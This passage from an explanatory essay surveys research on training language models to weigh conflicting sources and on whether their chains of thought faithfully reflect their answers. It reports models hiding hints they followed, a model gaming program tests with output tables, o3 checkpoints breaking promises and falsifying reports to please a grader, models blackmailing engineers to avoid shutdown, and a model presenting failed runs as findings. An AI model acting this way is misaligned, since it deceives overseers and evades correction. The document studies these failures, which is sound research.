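This method still rewards lucky guesses, however. In the earlier example about the mill's workforce, two of the eight rollouts were right, so the method would not use the PRM. *ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on questions about images, does the reverse. It gives the grader a full reference solution and withholds the reward from correct answers with poor reasoning, much as an entailment gate withholds it from answers with unsupported claims. A trainer could do the same for conflicting sources by giving the grader an expert's account of how to weigh them, but the grader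 might then mark down a different and equally sound approach.

The choice between these methods depends on which mistakes the trainer can tolerate.

| Method | Right answer, poor reasoning | Wrong answer, sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the answer only | Full reward | No reward |
| Average the answer and step scores | Partial reward | Partial reward |
| Use step scores only if every answer is wrong | Full reward | Credit only if the whole group is wrong |
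| Reward the answer only if the reasoning passes | No reward | No reward |

The last column matters more for weighing sources than for mathematics, because sound judgment about sources often leads to a wrong answer. Averaging is the only one of these methods that always gives such judgment some credit. Averaging also gives a model the most opportunity to tailor its steps to the grader, since the step scores affect the reward on every question.

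*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes using programs to check reasoning steps wherever the steps' structure allows it. For the mill fire, a program could confirm that a quotation appears in the inspector's report, that the memoir dates from fifty years after the fire, or that two newspaper articles share most of their text. A person or a learned grader would still have to decide how much less to believe the memoir because it was written so long after the fire.

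## Checking whether stated reasoning produced the answer

Rewarding good reasoning steps can improve a model's explanation without changing how the model reaches its answer. A trainer who reads the chain of thought for signs of good judgment therefore has to first test whether that reasoning produced the answer.

The reasoning can go wrong in several ways, which need different checks:

| Failure | In the mill example | How to detect it |
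|---|---|---|
| Unused reasoning | The model writes about disinterested eyewitnesses but would answer "boiler room" without that paragraph | Cut or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| Omitted cause | Document order decides the answer, and the reasoning never mentions it | Change the suspected cause and see whether the reasoning acknowledges it |
| Unsound reasoning | The model writes that the first document is usually right, and follows that rule | Grade the steps |

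Unused reasoning and omitted causes are failures of faithfulness. Grading the steps won't reveal either, because every sentence about eyewitnesses may be true and well argued. Unsound reasoning, however, can be faithful. Some cases are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called an impossible confidence interval suspicious, then moved its estimate most of the way to the analyst's figure. A grader would have given it credit for a doubt that hardly affected its estimate.

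### Planting a hint

To find out whether a model leaves out causes, an experimenter can add one. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. The experimenter keeps the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused those changes. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

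$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of this test. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models often used a hint without mentioning it. The researchers also tracked how often a model acknowledged hints during reinforcement learning on final answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that this rate rose early in training and then levelled off, so more training of the same kind was not a solution.

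An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the test on three small models. In every setting, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers without naming the hint. For example, a model told that a professor favours lightning might reason about storms and reach "lightning" without mentioning the professor.

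Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. Given 16 attempts at a question with the professor hint, one model acknowledged the hint at least once nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the omissions come from compression. It should reassure a trainer less, because a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of its attempts could reach the same figure ($1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$). Extra attempts hardly raised the rate for less conspicuous hints, such as an answer in the prompt's metadata.

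Following a hint can be reasonable, as with the answer keys in the MIST test, provided the model discloses it in its reasoning. For questions about conflicting sources, a trainer can instead change something that should not affect the answer, such as the order of the inspector's report and the memoir. If the swap changes the answer from "boiler room" to "lightning" and both chains of thought discuss only the witnesses' motives, the stated reasoning omits what decided the answer. The method's weakness is that the trainer has to guess the cause in advance.

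### Cutting, altering and shuffling

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for unused reasoning by cutting off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and having the model answer from what remained. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half probably did not affect it. The researchers cautioned that unused reasoning is not quite the same as unfaithful reasoning. A model might see at once which of two witnesses is more reliable, then accurately explain why in reasoning that no longer affects its answer.

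Another approach is to alter the reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps to find where in the chain the text most influences the answer. In the mill example, a trainer could change "the family had an insurance claim that depended on the cause" to "the family had nothing to gain" and see whether the model then gives the memoir more weight.

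Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that cutting and altering both change the information in front of the model. The answer may change because a fact has disappeared or a false one has arrived, whether or not the model was following the argument. They shuffle the steps instead, which keeps each step's content, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}^{(j)})$$

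Here $s$ is the original reasoning, $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$ is one of $M$ shuffled versions, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and that reasoning.

This suits puzzles in which each step builds on the last, but it works poorly for weighing sources. The inspector saw the ruins, the memoir came fifty years later, and the family had a claim at stake. These points support "boiler room" in any order, so good reasoning could score close to zero. Yu and colleagues also compute $\ell$ with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so a high score shows that the original model would have depended on the order of the steps, but the trained model may not.

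### Accuracy without reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* applies two such measures before and after RLVR. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of the truncation test. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer after only the first $k$ of its $T$ reasoning tokens. Then:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

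Each Bernoulli distribution represents a probability as a weighted coin, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a model gives "boiler room" a probability of 0.50 for the first three-quarters of its reasoning and 0.95 from then on. The divergence between the two is 0.21 bits, so CIR is about 0.15. If the probability had been 0.95 from the first word, CIR would be zero.

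A low CIR is harder to interpret when the evidence is weak. If two causes are equally likely beforehand and the only source is right 80% of the time, sound reasoning should raise the model's probability for the cause the source supports from 0.50 to 0.80. The divergence is then only 0.07 bits, even if the model relied fully on its stated reasoning.

The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, leaving $t'$, and have GPT-4o mini work out an answer with and without the question $q$:

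$$\text{SR} = \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(q, t') = \hat{y}(t')\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the answer GPT-4o mini gives, so SR is 1 when its two answers match and 0 when they differ. If the reasoning is vague, GPT-4o mini needs the question and the two answers differ. SR would need changes before a trainer could use it on documents. Deleting "boiler room" from a chain of thought about the mill also deletes what the inspector found.

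The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with 20,000 examples per task. RLVR lowered CIR on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, meaning that the answer was largely fixed before the reasoning began. In the most extreme example, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, and its entire chain of thought became "reasoning process here", copied from the formatting instructions.

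A further experiment supports the view that this reasoning did not contribute to the answers. The researchers trained other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. These copies were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the reasoning model on tasks where both of its scores had finished below 0.15. The reasoning model was 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one score had finished high.

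Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. The boundary is not sharp, since both scores also rose on hard competition mathematics, where accuracy gained 45 points (from 11% to 56%). CIR rose there from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Results also varied with model size. Most tasks ended with low scores in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while SR generally improved in a 7-billion-parameter model.

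These results fit the way GRPO assigns credit. It reinforces whatever text came before a right answer, including text that made no difference. If a model has to work through a problem to get the answer, rollouts with real reasoning succeed more often, so training favours them. Training doesn't favour real reasoning in this way when the model can get the answer without it. Questions about conflicting documents may well be like the easy puzzles, because both candidate answers are already in the prompt and the model only has to pick one.

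### Reasoning that reveals more

Xiong and colleagues found that RLVR can also make reasoning more informative. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model built from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with rewards for accuracy and format only. A monitor, which was another language model, then read the chains of thought and judged whether a planted hint had influenced each answer. Their score for monitorability is:

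$$\text{monitorability} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor detects, and TNR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero, and one that was right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer would score 0.64. The table shows how the score changed during training, averaged over the two models and three subject areas.

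| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, so random variation inflates them somewhat. Still, the pattern matches the earlier finding of a quick rise followed by a plateau. It also depends heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it substantially harder to monitor on code. Training the smaller model for 600 steps on instruction-following tasks, after 600 steps on everything else, raised its peak score from 0.42 to 0.57. Gains in monitorability did not track gains in ability.

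These gains do not imply that the models came to rely more on their reasoning. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to narrower, more predictable outputs and greater attention to the prompt. The answer's attention to the reasoning was lower in the more monitorable checkpoints. They point out that a model could score well by following the prompt closely while its reasoning remained a rationalization.

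One test replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and measured whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on this test usually did well on the hint test too, which suggests that the improvement was partly genuine. In the smaller model, the two tests agreed on mathematics but much less consistently on general questions.

### Why the findings differ

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Those in the ReasoningGym experiments could follow instructions but hadn't been trained to reason before answering. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned from long written examples of reasoning, so they could produce reasoning worth reinforcing when RLVR began.

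An experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, another model without prior reasoning training, on ordinary mathematics problems with no hints. In tests with wrong hints, the model became less and less likely over the course of training to acknowledge a hint it had followed. Xiong and colleagues saw acknowledgement improve early in training on mathematics, but they started from reasoning models.

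Task difficulty also matters. If the model can solve a puzzle without reasoning, it has no incentive to reason. If a problem is too hard, few rollouts earn any reward, so training has little to reinforce. Xiong and colleagues found an average monitorability of 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 on a mixture, and 0.21 on hard ones.

Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same models. Jia and colleagues planted hints in science questions. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it 89% of the time, compared with 54% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the other model's, which would suggest that they depended less on the reasoning. Another measure, which compares how sensitive the answer is to small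 changes in the reasoning and in the prompt, indicated that Qwen3-8B depended more on its reasoning, consistent with the hint test. Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking measure is biased and unreliable on its own.

A test of whether a model acknowledges a hint and a test of whether its answer depends on its reasoning could disagree even if both are accurate. A chain of thought can mention every influence on the answer without affecting it, and a model can depend on reasoning that omits an influence. RLVR could therefore make a hint easier to spot in the chain of thought while making the answer depend less on that reasoning. A trainer who wants to know why a model preferred the inspector needs to run both tests, even if the model has improved on one.

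### Answers that contradict the reasoning

A model's answer to a question about an image can visibly contradict its stated reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on counting and spatial questions. They call a response faithful if its answer agrees with the conclusion of its reasoning, which is easier to check than whether the reasoning caused the answer. During training, accuracy rose and agreement generally fell. In one example from an existing model, the conclusion of the reasoning was wrong but the answer was correct.

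Part of the experiment resembles an attempt to train calibrated skepticism. Zhao and colleagues added a caption or the beginning of a chain of thought to 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of these additions were correct and half were misleading. They included the correct ones so that the model would not learn to distrust all added text. The model became much better at resisting misleading captions, and its accuracy with them approached its accuracy without any caption. But the agreement between its reasoning and its answers kept drifting downwards.

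Zhao and colleagues then gave credit only when the answer was correct and the reasoning agreed with it. This restored agreement on ordinary questions. When this reward was combined with the added captions and reasoning, however, the model learned to follow correct captions and openings, which earned full reward without effort, and never learned to tell good ones from bad. They conclude that a model needs some ability to tell them apart before such training can work. Results also varied between repeated runs, sometimes by more than the effect of changing the data, so the details of any one run deserve caution.

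### Restoring the link

The simplest remedy for unused reasoning is to train the model on good reasoning before RLVR. In the ReasoningGym experiments, the researchers took eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, fine-tuned the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out, and then ran RLVR as before.

| Explanations per task | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
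|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without explanations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Even two examples kept the reasoning from collapsing. For questions about sources, the equivalent would be a few dozen expert accounts of how to weigh conflicting documents, which would take far less work than grading every step of every rollout.

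*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found something similar on a task that calls for judgment, predicting which research ideas will succeed. Partway through reinforcement learning on outcomes, one model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the reward for correct formatting. Models first trained on written reasoning continued to reason coherently, but with another version of GRPO, the reasoning shrank even after this training.

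A trainer without expert examples can add one of the measures to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

In the ReasoningGym experiments, rewarding either score generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, but SR still improved when the researchers calculated it without such repetition.

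Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on two types of puzzle, using each measure as an additional reward for correct answers, and got less encouraging results when they tested it on five other types.

| Added reward | Trained puzzle types | Other puzzle types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| SR | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Shuffling | 34.5% | 46.8% |

The model trained with CIR did worse on other puzzles than the untrained model, which scored 37.0%. Yu and colleagues report that rewards based on cutting or altering a model's reasoning made that reasoning less informative and discouraged exploration and self-correction. One possible reason is that the CIR formula gives a higher score the longer a model puts off the decisive step. The score in the earlier example would rise from 0.15 to nearly 0.20 if the model stayed undecided until the last 5% of its reasoning. An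 investigator who recognised a forged document on the first page would score very low.

The shuffling reward did best, although its 3-point lead over SR on 500 problems could be due to chance. It also raised the share of influential hints that were acknowledged to 34%, compared with 20% for the best alternative, but most still went unmentioned.

Jia and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the update. They describe faithful reasoning as a flow of information from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, with no shortcut from $P$ to $A$. One of their conditions, completeness, is that the prompt should say almost nothing further about the answer once the reasoning is known:

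$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

The left side is the information that $P$ adds about $A$ once $C$ is known. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning violates this condition. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, runs the model as usual but lets only chain-of-thought positions contribute directly to the weight update.

A test of CoT Gradient used arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often and rarely mentioned them. Training with CoT Gradient made the model mention the guess much more often and answer more accurately when the guess was wrong.

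In a second task, the model was rewarded for repairing faulty programs so that they passed a set of visible tests. It learned to write tables of the expected outputs, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model's chain of thought described a genuine repair. After training with CoT Gradient, the model still cheated, but its chain of thought usually revealed the cheating.

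Completeness is a natural requirement for arithmetic but a demanding one for questions about documents. An answer about the mill should depend on the inspector's report, and completeness requires the reasoning to copy out everything in the report that affects the answer. A model that checks a date in the report while writing its answer would violate this requirement even if it hid nothing.

Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text can also make it less revealing. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened when models were trained against a monitor's objections. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) examine more generally when it is safe to optimise the chain of thought. The risk is greatest when the reward for the answer conflicts with the reward for the reasoning. If choosing the first document earns reward for correct answers, but admitting it loses reward for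 poor reasoning, the model earns the most by choosing the first document and leaving that out of its reasoning. A trainer can reduce this conflict by first fixing the questions so that document order no longer predicts the answer, and only then penalising the text.

Making the answer depend on the reasoning also makes unsound reasoning more dangerous. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO with a reward for answers alone reduced unsupported claims in a small model's answers but increased them in its chains of thought. They then wrote new questions based on false steps that had preceded correct answers, and two small models gave unsupported answers to 59% and 49% of them. These rates were raised by the deliberate choice of questions that caused the most errors. A model might pass every test of faithfulness even if it concluded that the fire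 started in the boiler room from the false premise that fire inspectors are never wrong.

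## Testing transfer to questions without an answer key

Suppose a town council wants to know whether the mill's owner had received a warning about the boiler before the fire. A retired foreman said he had, the owner's letters suggest he hadn't, and no surviving record settles it. People most need help weighing evidence on questions like this, in disputed history, policy and early science. But a trainer can only reward answers that somebody can check, and then has to test whether the model weighs evidence as well on questions that nobody can.

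Some training carries over to new data. RLCR halved the calibration error on unfamiliar datasets, and SCOPE made two models harder to mislead on the MIST questions, although training on swapped reliability labels had no detectable effect on a model with 8 billion parameters. All of these tests used questions with known answers.

### Scoring an update when nobody knows the answer

Without an answer key, a trainer can't measure accuracy but can still measure how far a model's belief moves. Bayes' rule gives the correct shift in log-odds from the source's reliability alone. Suppose the prompt says that investigators could check ten of the foreman's other statements about the mill, and that eight were true. The formula that Huang and colleagues derived for track records makes him 75% reliable, so his claim that there was a warning should raise its log-odds by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. A model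 that started at 40% should move to 67%, whether or not the warning happened.

Repeating this with sources of different reliability $r$ lets the experimenter fit a line to the shifts:

$$\Delta = a + b\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the movement in log-odds towards the source's claim. A model that weighs sources correctly has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A model that ignores every source has $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, and one that treats every source as 80% accurate has $a = 1.39$ and $b = 0$. Guo and colleagues' results with advisers whose accuracy was stated correspond to a $b$ of about 0.25 for Qwen and 0.07 for Gemma.

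The share of a training gain that transfers is then:

$$T = \frac{b_{\text{new, after}} - b_{\text{new, before}}}{b_{\text{trained, after}} - b_{\text{trained, before}}}$$

If training raises $b$ from 0.25 to 0.85 on questions about mill fires, but only from 0.25 to 0.40 on questions about trade policy, a quarter of the gain has transferred.

This test assumes that the foreman is as reliable about the warning as about everything else, but a careful reader might doubt that if the foreman had a grudge against the owner. The test also gives the model the source's track record, so it can't show how well the model would judge a source without one. To test that, an experimenter could take early scientific findings that other laboratories are about to repeat, record the probability the model gives each finding of holding up, and wait for the results. This takes many questions, because single outcomes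 are noisy. On policy questions, the test covers only the factual part, such as whether a tariff lowered wages, and not whether the tariff was worth having.

### What to hold back from training

To test transfer, the trainer has to keep some kinds of question out of training altogether. A test on new questions of the kinds used in training would reveal little, since the same shortcuts would work on them.

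| What changes | Used in training | Held back for the test | Shortcut it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Industrial accidents | Trade policy, disputed battles, early drug trials | Rules that work only for fires |
| Source type | Inspectors, ledgers, memoirs | Leaked emails, preprints, the model's own earlier answers | "Inspectors beat memoirs" |
| Format | Two labelled documents and a short answer | A long message thread and a request for a briefing | Copying the better-labelled document |
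| Incentive | A prompt that looks like an exercise | A user who hopes for one conclusion, or no sign of anyone checking | Giving the answer a grader would want |

The trainer should change one row at a time to find which change stops the habit from transferring, and then change all four together, because real requests differ from the training data in several ways at once. A second copy of the model, trained for just as long on mathematics, serves as a control. If its $b$ rises as much on the held-back questions, the training on sources did not cause the first copy's rise.

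The trainer should also decide what counts as failure before seeing any results, because a trainer who sets the standard afterwards can make almost any result count as a success. The clearest failure is a $b$ on held-back questions that is no higher than the control's. A fall in both $a$ and $b$ towards zero is worse, because the model has learned blanket distrust, even if it resists more false claims. It is also a failure if $b$ is high when the prompt looks like an exercise and low when a user wants a particular answer. A reasonable standard would be that at least half of the gain remains after each change, though the exact figure is arbitrary.

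### Weighing evidence or pleasing the grader

A model might do well on held-back subjects without having learned to judge a source's access and motive. People who write questions to teach source weighing usually make the disinterested eyewitness right, so the model might instead learn to recognise these exercises and give the answer the author probably wanted. It would still choose the inspector over the grandson, and it could do well on battles and drug trials if the prompts still looked like exercises. The town council's question was not written as an exercise, and if the council hopes to sue the owner's heirs, a model that has learned to give the wanted answer may well conclude that there was a warning.

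*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, presents a way to tell such models apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers change those beliefs and check whether the behaviour changes too.

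Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because the model may disbelieve it or treat it as a trap. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. The researchers instead fine-tune the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that present the preference as an established fact. These documents describe what the grader rewards but not how any model responds, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

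Changing the belief about the grader alone would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that graders reward double quotation marks in code may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of the model on opposite pairs of beliefs. For the first copy, the grader prefers a feature and another party, such as the users, prefers its opposite. For the second copy, both preferences are reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of each copy's responses that have the feature, the measure is the difference between them in log-odds:

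$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, and the original model had already tended to favour the grader.

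They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets and mixed in the other two.

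Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows the share of promises each copy broke and the gap in log-odds calculated from those shares.

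| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behaviour little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its word. This honesty is still worrying, because it would probably disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

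Training a model to cheat on tests also increased its reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one model, but it suggests that RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking.

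A trainer could adapt the method to questions about sources. One copy of the model would read that graders reward agreement with official records, while historians want each source judged on its access and motives. The other copy would read the same text with graders and historians swapped. Both would then assess an official report by an inspector the owner had paid. If the first copy rates the report reliable and the second rates it unreliable, the model's apparent skepticism depends on what it was told earns reward. If both rate it equally unreliable, that dependence is less likely. The trainer would still need the measurements of $a$ and $b$, since a model that distrusts everything would also give the same answer in both copies.

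### Why varied training may not be enough

The usual remedy for a shortcut is more varied training data. To see why this might not remove reward-seeking, it helps to know how training spreads habits that nobody chose to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each rollout becomes more common in proportion to its reward $r$, the equation is:

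$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if a rollout has some trait and 0 if it does not, and bars denote averages. Suppose that 20% of rollouts speculate about what the answer key says, and that those rollouts are right 70% of the time and the rest 50%. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.032, so after one round the trait's share rises by about 6 points, to 26%. The speculation could spread just as fast without helping, if it tended to occur in rollouts that were right for other reasons. In models trained with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely tracked the actual changes in traits.

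Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so that a developer can address the cause. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is diverse enough.

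Varied training can eliminate rules about inspectors and memoirs, but it may not separate sound weighing of evidence from guessing what the question's author wants, because both strategies work on every subject. Suppose that trusting inspectors gives the right answer to 90% of questions about mills and 50% of other questions, and that guessing what the author wants gives the right answer to 80% of questions on any subject. If every question is about mills, trusting inspectors earns more reward. If mills are one of ten equally common subjects, trusting inspectors is right only 54% of the time, while guessing what the author wants is still right 80% of the time. Sound weighing of evidence gains an advantage over trusting inspectors in the same way.

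A trainer could add questions on which the obvious "exercise" answer is wrong. These would penalise a model with a crude idea of what graders want, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets full reward, so training would not penalise it. These frameworks concern traits in general, and neither the equation nor the toy model shows how often reward-seeking would beat weighing evidence well in a real training run.

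### Teaching reasons as well as results

Another approach is to teach a model why an answer is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with its model Claude. Earlier research had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training Claude directly on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas brought its misbehaviour on the test close to zero, although the advice had little in common with the test.

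The explanations seem to have mattered more than the example behaviour. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the work, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses cut it to 3%. Training on about 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories of AI systems behaving well, reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

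Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. Two trainers could therefore use the same questions about sources, see the same scores, and produce models that behave differently on the council's question.

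Alignment training does not always generalize this well. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Trainers should therefore test whether explanations transfer rather than assume they do.

All of this research measures conduct, such as whether a model blackmails someone or breaks a promise, and not how a model weighs evidence. An ethical principle such as "do not blackmail" applies fully in almost any setting, but how much to discount an interested witness depends on the case. Explanations might therefore help even more with weighing sources, since examples alone rarely show which feature of a source mattered. But explanations could also teach a model to write persuasively about motives and still trust the wrong document.

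### Judgment in research work

Research is a good place to look for these failures because much of it has no answer key. The research group Epoch AI had models attempt its staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in the first round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment.

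One failure was a direct mistake in weighing evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A skeptical researcher would have suspected the experiment first, especially after so many empty responses.

In the next round, which tested newer models, none of the six met Epoch's standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, they tended to rely on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model favours work because it is its own, it is failing to weigh sources, which would be harmful on questions that nobody can check, where its first answer may never be corrected. The preference could also come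 from poor taste in research. Swapping the names on the two pieces of work would distinguish these explanations, so the held-back source types should include a model's own earlier answers.

Epoch's results describe finished models on one organisation's tasks. They do not compare models before and after reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether rewards for checked answers caused the failures or reduced them.

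Training for reasoning can change a model's behaviour on other tasks. In the audit by Kini and colleagues, models trained with GRPO to reason better had an average toxicity score of 31% when continuing provocative text under a neutral prompt, compared with 18% for the models they were built from. The audit also covered stereotyping, privacy and ethics, but not trust in conflicting sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured trust in sources and found that newer and larger models did no better, but those models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics and code.

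None of these studies directly tests whether training in mathematics or code changes how a model weighs evidence on other subjects. A researcher could test this without much difficulty by using Olmo 3's published checkpoints to measure $a$ and $b$ on disputed questions before and after RLVR. To isolate the effect of mathematics, the researcher could then train two copies of the earlier checkpoint on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other only for formatting, and ask both about the foreman.
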